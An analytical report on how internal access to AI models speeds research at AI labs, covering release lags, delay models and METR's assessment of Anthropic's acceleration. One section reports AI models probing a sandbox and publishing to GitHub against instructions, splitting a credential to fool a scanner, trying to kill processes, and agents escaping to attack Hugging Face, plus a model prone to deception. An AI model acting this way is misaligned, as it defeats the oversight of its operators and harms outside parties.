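Here too, OpenAI doesn't say which models the figure covers, but it probably includes both released and unreleased ones. If staff got Astra in late July, nearly all of this data comes from older models, and Astra may need less help than they did.

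More recent tests suggest that people are still needed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organisation gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's capabilities index. According to Globaia's summary of METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, AI working entirely on its own could not yet add much to the most important parts of model training.

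More agents also produce more work for people to check. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

People already see very little of what the agents do. In August Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. IT之家 reports that only the 50 or so highest-priority transcripts go to a human reviewer.

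### Unreliable models and checks before use

New models can also fail in ways that their developer hasn't yet learned to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some staff got access to an unreleased model that was trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

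In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It achieved a significant improvement by developing a new way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its work.

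OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's public model. The run produced useful AI research, but it was also a security failure and leaked an internal research idea.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran, so the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

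OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. One of the missed actions was an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out.

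OpenAI then restored limited access. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative and still slowed researchers somewhat, and the company was adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before general staff access served a similar purpose but took only 24 hours.

A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, never reached its planned October release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. OpenAI plans to fix these problems and use the model's technical base in later GPT-6 models, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra ne respecte pas les standards de sécurité d'OpenAI* (Begeek, 2026).

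### Cost and computing power

Few companies could give every researcher $7,000 of inference a day. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the price it charges, but agents take up chips that experiments could use. OpenAI says computing power is one of the limits on research progress and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Agents also increase the demand for chips by helping researchers write and launch more experiments.

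The largest uses are on a scale far beyond what a company could give every researcher. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Liberty reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a next-generation model significantly more capable than Astra. A company can run that many agents for one important problem, but it has to choose which one.

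Safeguards also use computing power. According to Dong, Sottiaux said in an interview after DevDay that OpenAI devotes a very large share of its computing power to safety systems. Using a model that needs close monitoring therefore takes more computing power than running the model alone.

### The restrictions of July and August 2026

OpenAI's report describes in unusual detail what happened when the company restricted work on its latest models. A swarm of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provided containers for training. Containers are separate software environments in which a model can run code and attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. OpenAI later restored the service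 with significant additional restrictions.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, to strengthen its research environments, test them against simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Research did not stop altogether. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work remained on hold, but the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply as teams adapted to the new environment. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments went to runs to test the safety and security improvements.

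The second set of restrictions began on 7 August and applied specifically to Astra. Researchers had to run the model in higher-security environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety policy. Expert-led tests confirmed the concern when Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

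In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra beforehand:

0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9

Setting the total before the restrictions at 100 gives the following amounts.

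| | Before 7 August | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and that anecdotal reports from staff support this.

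The July restrictions had a very different effect, probably because OpenAI shut down a training service that many projects shared. Researchers could work on other models when OpenAI restricted a single one, but switching models helped much less when they lost the training service.

These figures cover computing for reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much staff used Astra as a coding assistant. They also compare one week with a period when the July restrictions had already reduced Astra's share and when much of its remaining computing went to safety tests. In an ordinary week, the same restriction might have displaced much more research.

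OpenAI may have lost more than 2% of its research even though it kept its chips busy. Some experiments would have been just as useful on an older model, but others were presumably about Astra itself and had to wait. How much the restrictions slowed research depends on how many experiments were of each kind, which OpenAI's figures don't show.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects such restrictions to matter more. He says that checking models by reading their written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Kahn quotes his prediction that AI progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

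## How does early access change the length of one improvement cycle?

The effective cycle time runs from when researchers first use an improved model to when they first use the next improved model it helped build. If researchers can use a model before its release, the release lag no longer lengthens the cycle. But progress speeds up by less than the shorter cycle suggests, because researchers waiting for a new model can still use the old one.

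### Counting the cycles

Suppose two developers each need four months to build a new model and another two to release it. The first lets its researchers use each model as soon as it is built, and starts on the next one immediately. The second makes its researchers wait for the release, and only then starts on the next model. The first developer's cycle takes four months and the second's takes six, so in two years the first completes six cycles and the second completes four.

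The difference grows if better models also make building faster. If each generation cuts the building time by 10% while release still takes two months, the developer with early access now completes eight cycles in two years, while the one that waits still completes four. For the developer that waits, release takes up a third of the first cycle and about 41% of the fourth.

These examples exaggerate how much waiting slows a developer, because no company would leave its researchers idle for two months. If the developer that waits starts building each model as soon as the previous one is ready, it also produces a model every four months. Its researchers still spend the first two months of each build using an older model before they get the new one. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the last, the developer loses about six days of work per generation.

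Early access doesn't make release free, either, because the launch work that Patel describes takes people and computing power away from building the successor.

### What release dates reveal

A model's release date R is its internal availability date A plus its release lag L. For two consecutive models, 1 and 2, this gives

R₂ − R₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

The time between two models' releases equals the time between their internal availability dates plus the change in the lag from internal availability to release. In the earlier fictional timeline, models A and B became available internally three months apart and the lag grew by one month, so their releases were four months apart.

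When the lag is constant, the last term is zero, and the time between releases equals the time between new internal models. If a developer releases a model every four months, its staff also get a new one every four months, whether the lag is two weeks or a year. Outsiders measure any change in this pace correctly, but they learn about it late.

When the lag between internal access and public release changes, the time between public releases differs from the time between internal ones. If the lag grows by a month with each model, staff can get a model every three months while the public gets one every four. A shrinking lag makes development look faster than it is, but only for a while, since the lag can't fall below zero. Over many releases the differences mostly cancel out, because only the first and last lags affect the average. If the lag rises from two months to four over seven releases,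 the average public interval is only about ten days longer than the internal one.

The time between two releases can differ greatly from the time between the dates staff got the models. Anthropic's releases of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 were 69 days apart. METR got access to 5.1 about 14 days before its release and to 5.2 about 47 days before. If staff got each model on the same day as METR, the two arrived about 36 days apart. Staff probably had both models earlier than METR did, so the true interval could be shorter or longer.

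The identity covers only models that the developer releases. If a company's staff get a new model every four months but the company releases only every second one, the public gets a model every eight months, and each release looks like an unusually big step. An unreleased model can also contribute to later ones. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but plans to use its technical base in later models.

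The effective cycle time depends on which model helped to build which, and even a complete list of internal availability dates wouldn't show that. Suppose staff get a new model every three months, but a pretraining run and its preparation take five months. A model that arrives during the run is too late to influence the run's design, though it can still help to fix problems and contribute to post-training. The cycle length for the same model therefore varies with the kind of work.

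### Checkpoints blur the cycle

Researchers can start using a model before its training ends by working with a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes staff using early versions of a coding model to improve the training of later versions and support their deployment. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during the run and propose fixes. In early testing, one researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate this, ran them over all the session logs and reported the results.

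OpenAI calls GPT‑5.3‑Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The announcement gives no measure of how much time this saved. "Codex" is also the name of the product, so an earlier model may have done some of the work attributed to Codex. Still, the announcement's examples show feedback within a single model generation, before the model was finished.

Frequent checkpoints keep researchers closer to the best existing version. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model improves steadily by 8 points over four months of training. Researchers who get only the final version are on average 4 points behind the newest weights during those months. With a new checkpoint every month, they are 1 point behind, and with one every week, about a quarter of a point. Model improvements then feed back into research nearly continuously, and the boundary between one generation and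 the next matters less.

The nearly continuous loop applies mainly to post-training, when each checkpoint can already do useful work, because a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is little use as a research assistant. Safety checks also limit how often staff can switch to a newer checkpoint. If every weekly checkpoint needed the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the review would take up one day in seven.

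The interval between checkpoints can be much shorter than a week. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on real users' sessions and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. However, the improvement comes from users' reactions and doesn't depend on Composer doing AI research.

Cursor's method also needs people to be using the model. According to the company, simulating the computer that Composer works on is much easier than simulating the person directing it, so real sessions give better training material. Delaying a model's release would slow this kind of loop, unless the developer's own staff could generate enough sessions.

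### What improves at once and what has to wait

A better model can help with work in progress on the day staff get it, before the next generation of models is built. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

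Faster code helps experiments in the same way. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Large training runs are unlikely to gain nearly as much, because engineers have already worked hard on the code for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that code that already runs a chip at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast.

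Experiments also use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. A better assistant can therefore affect a large part of the research immediately, even if the next big training run is months away.

Changes to the training method take longer to produce benefits. OpenAI explains that researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs, and integrate it into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. An AI assistant can speed up the preparation, but a new architecture doesn't improve models already in use.

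| Kind of work | When a better model can help | When the result improves the AI that researchers use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a training run in progress | At once | At the next usable checkpoint |
| Better prompts and tools | At once | At once |
| A new reinforcement learning method | At once, during design and testing | After further post-training |
| A new architecture or pretraining method | At once, during design and testing | After a new pretraining run |

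Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much the wait for retraining would matter in a future where AI does all AI research. It is a rough research note and assumes that a training run takes three months.

Its theoretical estimate assumes that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If models have to be retrained, the developer also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

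The effect is much larger in Forethought's spreadsheet models. In one case, retraining lengthens the process from about 5 months to 16 if the first training run takes 100 days, and to 10 if it takes 30 days. The process ends when capability becomes infinite in the equations, so the differences between these figures are more meaningful than the figures themselves.

The results differ mainly because the theoretical estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along, while the spreadsheets start with long runs at a time when software is already improving ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The theoretical estimate also assumes that research and retraining alternate. In practice they overlap, because researchers can keep improving their methods while a model trains.

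### A simple model of delay

When work overlaps like this, the age of the AI help that researchers get is more informative than the number of cycles. The simplest way to express this is to make the rate of progress at time t proportional to capability at an earlier time, t − τ:

dC/dt = b · C(t − τ)

Here C is capability, b is the strength of the feedback, and τ is the delay before an improvement starts to help with further research. If capability grows exponentially at a rate λ, then C(t) is proportional to e^(λt). Putting this into the equation and dividing by e^(λt) gives

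λ = b · e^(−λτ)

The factor e^(−λτ) is the capability of the models used in today's research as a fraction of the newest model's capability. With no delay, the factor equals 1 and capability grows at the full rate b. The table shows solutions to the equation for invented values of b.

| Delay | Growth rate, b = 1 per year | Doubling time | Growth rate, b = 4 per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
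| None | 1.00 | 8.3 months | 4.00 | 2.1 months |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 10.2 months | 2.27 | 3.7 months |
| 4 months | 0.77 | 10.8 months | 2.03 | 4.1 months |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 11.8 months | 1.71 | 4.9 months |

A shorter delay speeds up growth, but less than proportionally. With b at 1, halving the delay from six months to three raises the growth rate by only 16%. When growth is slow, a six-month-old model isn't far behind the newest one, so replacing it sooner brings a limited gain.

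If early access removes a two-month lag, about the average estimated for Anthropic in 2026, the two developers from the start of this section have delays of four and six months. With b at 1, the capability of the developer with early access grows about 10% faster. Over two years it increases 4.7-fold, compared with 4.1-fold for the other developer. This advantage is much smaller than six cycles against four, because both developers work continuously in the model, while one stopped in the cycle count.

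The advantage rises to 19% when b is 4. Stronger feedback makes capability grow more during the delay, so the older model is further out of date. Early access should therefore become more valuable as AI does more of the research, even if the release lag stays the same.

With a shorter delay, growth in this model settles at a higher rate, and the doubling time then stays constant. For the rate to keep rising, the delay would have to keep shrinking or the feedback get stronger.

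*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a more general equation, which takes the same form if research doesn't get harder as AI advances. Its λ is the rate at which a small additional improvement grows, not the growth rate of capability as a whole. The main scenarios set the delay, τ, to half a year, and a scenario with competing closed laboratories sets it to 0.30 years (about three and a half months). Burtsev chose these values as plausible assumptions, and nobody has yet published a measured value of τ.

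### How far can the simple model be trusted?

The simple model leaves out everything except AI help. People still choose the research directions, and companies also improve their models by buying more chips and data. Adding a steady contribution h that doesn't depend on AI help gives

λ = h + b · e^(−λτ)

If h and b are both 0.5 per year, growth without a delay is still 1.00, but a six-month delay lowers it to 0.83 instead of 0.70. How soon researchers get the latest model matters less when AI contributes less.

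A rough calculation from published estimates suggests that early access made Anthropic's staff about 54% more productive in 2026 than they would have been with public models alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each additional point on Epoch AI's ECI has raised AI research productivity by around 9%. Anthropic's staff had models that were on average about 5 points better than the public's on Anthropic's own scale, and 1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54. The calculation assumes that a point is worth about the same on both scales and that engineers judged their own speed accurately.

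Productivity gains of this kind don't translate fully into faster progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. If the 54% is mostly an engineering gain, early access might have sped up Anthropic's overall progress by about 15%. This guess rests on two rough estimates, but it seems more realistic than the 50% suggested by counting cycles.

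The simple model also assumes that research stays equally difficult. Burtsev includes a term for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, which I'll write here as d:

λ = b · e^(−λτ) − d

The effect of a small improvement grows if the ratio b/d is above 1, because the further improvements it leads to outweigh the growing difficulty, and fades if the ratio is below 1. The delay isn't part of this ratio, so early access can speed up a self-amplifying process but can't make a fading one self-amplifying. For example, with b at 1 and d at 0.5, a six-month delay lowers λ from 0.50 to 0.34. If b and d are equal, λ is zero whatever the delay.

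Burtsev also finds that the delay matters much more when research is very fast but the ratio b/d stays fixed. In that case, λ approaches ln(b/d)/τ. With a ratio of 2, an improvement's effect can double at most once per delay, or every six months if the delay is six months. Halving the delay would double this maximum rate. The small benefit of a shorter delay when b is 1 therefore applies to moderate feedback, and might not hold if AI made research far faster than it is now.

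Cunningham and colleagues' work suggests that research hadn't reached that stage by September 2026. They calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They estimate the actual increase at 9%, although they say it has been rising. The simple model always produces steady exponential growth, which they show is a special case on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. The model's constant doubling times are convenient for comparing delays but are a poor forecast.

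Unlimited computing power is probably the least realistic of the assumptions. A better model may suggest more experiments in a day than the available chips can run in a month. If a shortage of chips limits the pace of research, researchers gain little from getting the model earlier, unless it also helps them choose better experiments or write more efficient code. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive, so it is still unclear how much early access helps a company short of chips.

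A single fixed delay is a more reasonable simplification, at least when feedback is moderate. Suppose half the benefit of a better model comes immediately, through coding and debugging, and the other half comes after six months, through a new training run. If b totals 1, the growth rate is 0.83, compared with 0.82 for a single three-month delay. If b totals 4, the difference is larger, at 2.56 compared with 2.27. When feedback is strong, the work that benefits immediately has more influence on the growth rate, because the slower half relies on capability that is already far out of date.

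The delay can also change from one model to the next. More efficient training shortens it, while longer safety checks and larger training runs lengthen it. Once a company lets its researchers use each model straight away, it can't reduce the delay further by changing its release schedule. It would have to train and test its models faster, or find more improvements that don't need a new training run.

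## Has research inside the labs become faster?

Anthropic's models are very probably improving faster than they used to. METR's best estimate is that in October 2026 the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. The cause is harder to establish than the speed, because Anthropic was also hiring researchers and probably getting more out of reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a measurement of how much unreleased models in particular contributed.

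### How METR assessed Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

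*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment. It dated models by when staff got access to them, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the benchmark trend is the main part of the case that outsiders can examine.

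### The benchmark trend

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test problems is distributed, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

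Such assumptions matter more when the best models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark. In the index's formula, with a slope of 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, and a model 40 points above it scores 98%. The same ten-point gain would raise a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve. Near the top, a few faulty questions can hide a real improvement, and the index depends on the few benchmarks that are still hard.

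METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models. Saturation could hide some of the recent progress or make the index depend on a few hard tests at which Anthropic's models happen to be especially good, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the acceleration.

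The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a grader can check. METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement rests partly on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

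Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Mowshowitz cites a factor of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from its report on a Haiku model. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. These estimates broadly agree, but they aren't independent, because they come from Anthropic's data on many of the same models.

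A single large improvement can also look like a lasting increase in speed. Mythos Preview was much better than the models before it, and a jump like that makes a trend line steeper even if progress is equally fast before and after it. METR thinks the newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change in slope, and found that the data fitted quite well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The chart has too few models and too much uncertainty in each measurement to show whether the increase is lasting.

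### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. One researcher told METR that staff now tried far more ideas with AI's help, including experiments they would once have skipped because the coding alone took a day or two. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

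The meaning of "80% of the acceleration" depends on how the causes combine. Suppose progress has gone from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2. If the effects add, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. If the effects multiply, each cause has its own factor and the factors multiply to 2. Giving AI 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale makes its factor

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

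and leaves 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else. The table applies both methods across the range that wouldn't surprise METR.

| Overall acceleration | AI's contribution if effects add | AI's contribution if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The choice of method makes little difference compared with the uncertainty about the overall figure, or about the 80% itself.

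METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training, which would be the simplest alternative explanation. Larger training runs still contribute to progress, but they already did so in the earlier period.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the faster pace by October 2026. If both are true, the other causes must have faded while help from AI grew. That could happen if, for example, a new training method produced its largest gains first. But METR's reasons for thinking this shift happened are redacted, so the 80% figure is much harder for outsiders to check than the 1.9 figure.

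### What staff report about their own speed

Anthropic's staff have reported steadily larger benefits from AI:

| Time | Model | Self-reported increase in speed or output |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median of 2 times, average above 3, among heavy users |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Median of about 4 times |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | Average of about 12 times |

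The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The three surveys asked different groups of people, so the trend across them is also uncertain.

Even an accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast, since faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. What staff mean by the number also matters. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a strict interpretation. Under this interpretation, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

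A thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan raised similar doubts about the Opus 4.5 figures. Its writer pointed out that, taken at face value, the figures would put Anthropic ahead of even the most aggressive forecasts of AI progress, and suspected that staff had overestimated the benefit.

The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had faults besides its sample size and wording. METR found the answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's wider argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

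A 2025 trial gave METR reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Experienced software developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took about 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) also gave an AI agent a small set of the tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

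The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. Newer data from METR (2026) suggest that by early 2026 AI was more likely to speed developers up. But these data are skewed, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, and those who benefited most were less likely to take part. The 2025 trial is still relevant to staff surveys, because it showed that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

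Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own weaknesses. Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless argues that the increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. For example, if coding accounts for a third of research in a standard economic model, eight times as much code gives

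8^(1/3) = 2

times as much research. The assumption about quality is the weak point. If half the new lines are padding, the useful increase is fourfold and the result falls to about 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but took no part in the assessment and hadn't read the unredacted version.

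Cotra describes two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. METR's estimates of a factor of two and 80% appear to satisfy both conditions.

The weakest part of this reading is the earlier rate. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher than that average. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, instead of the 15.5 in its own baseline, a present rate of 29.5 points would be only 1.6 times as fast. METR's central estimate is also close enough to two that a small error could put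 the true figure on the other side of two. But the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet the first condition before the trend has doubled.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

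Cotra also argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If the growth of computing power hasn't changed, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose methods and computing power each contributed half of the old growth rate. Doubling the total would then require methods to improve three times as fast:

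0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If methods contributed two thirds of the old growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress two to three times as fast through labour alone would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research speeds up. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported in October, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because the estimate is very uncertain and the poll was informal.

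According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. A figure below about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, would now surprise METR. Greenblatt's prediction shows how far the new estimate is from what a well-informed researcher expected. It isn't an argument against the estimate, because Greenblatt made the prediction before METR published its assessment and later helped Cotra with the modelling. If AI caused most of a doubling, researchers probably gained much more from it than Greenblatt had thought, but something else may have caused a large part of the acceleration.

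### The case for other causes

Reinforcement learning is the best-supported alternative explanation for the acceleration in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI was then introducing reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody attributed that acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but did in late 2025, and it is visible even in the ordinary ECI. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

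Epoch AI provides independent evidence for the first part of this argument. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of an earlier acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models.

nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's own view that other causes were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. OpenAI's scores went on rising at the new rate after 2024 without much help from agents, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, takes a middle position. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that some of the speed-up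 came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, but that AI also greatly increased the amount of research labour.

Computing power for experiments is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that is separate from the much larger number of trials that researchers run beforehand. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should also give them more chips, because their extra ideas are worth little without tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

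software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and computing power for 45%. Applying this to METR's 80% gives

0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44

so AI's direct share would be 44% and the extra computing power's share 36%. With effects that multiply, AI's direct contribution to a doubling would fall from 1.74 to about 1.36.

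Tadepalli's result depends on Anthropic having been able to expand its experiments that much. Chips are scarce, and a company may have to take them from training or from paying customers. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and noted that more revenue means more money for computing power.

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may not conflict. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra productivity nor the extra chips. 80% is then the right figure for how much faster Anthropic is moving because of AI, while 44% is more useful for predicting what would happen if a company had better AI but couldn't get more chips.

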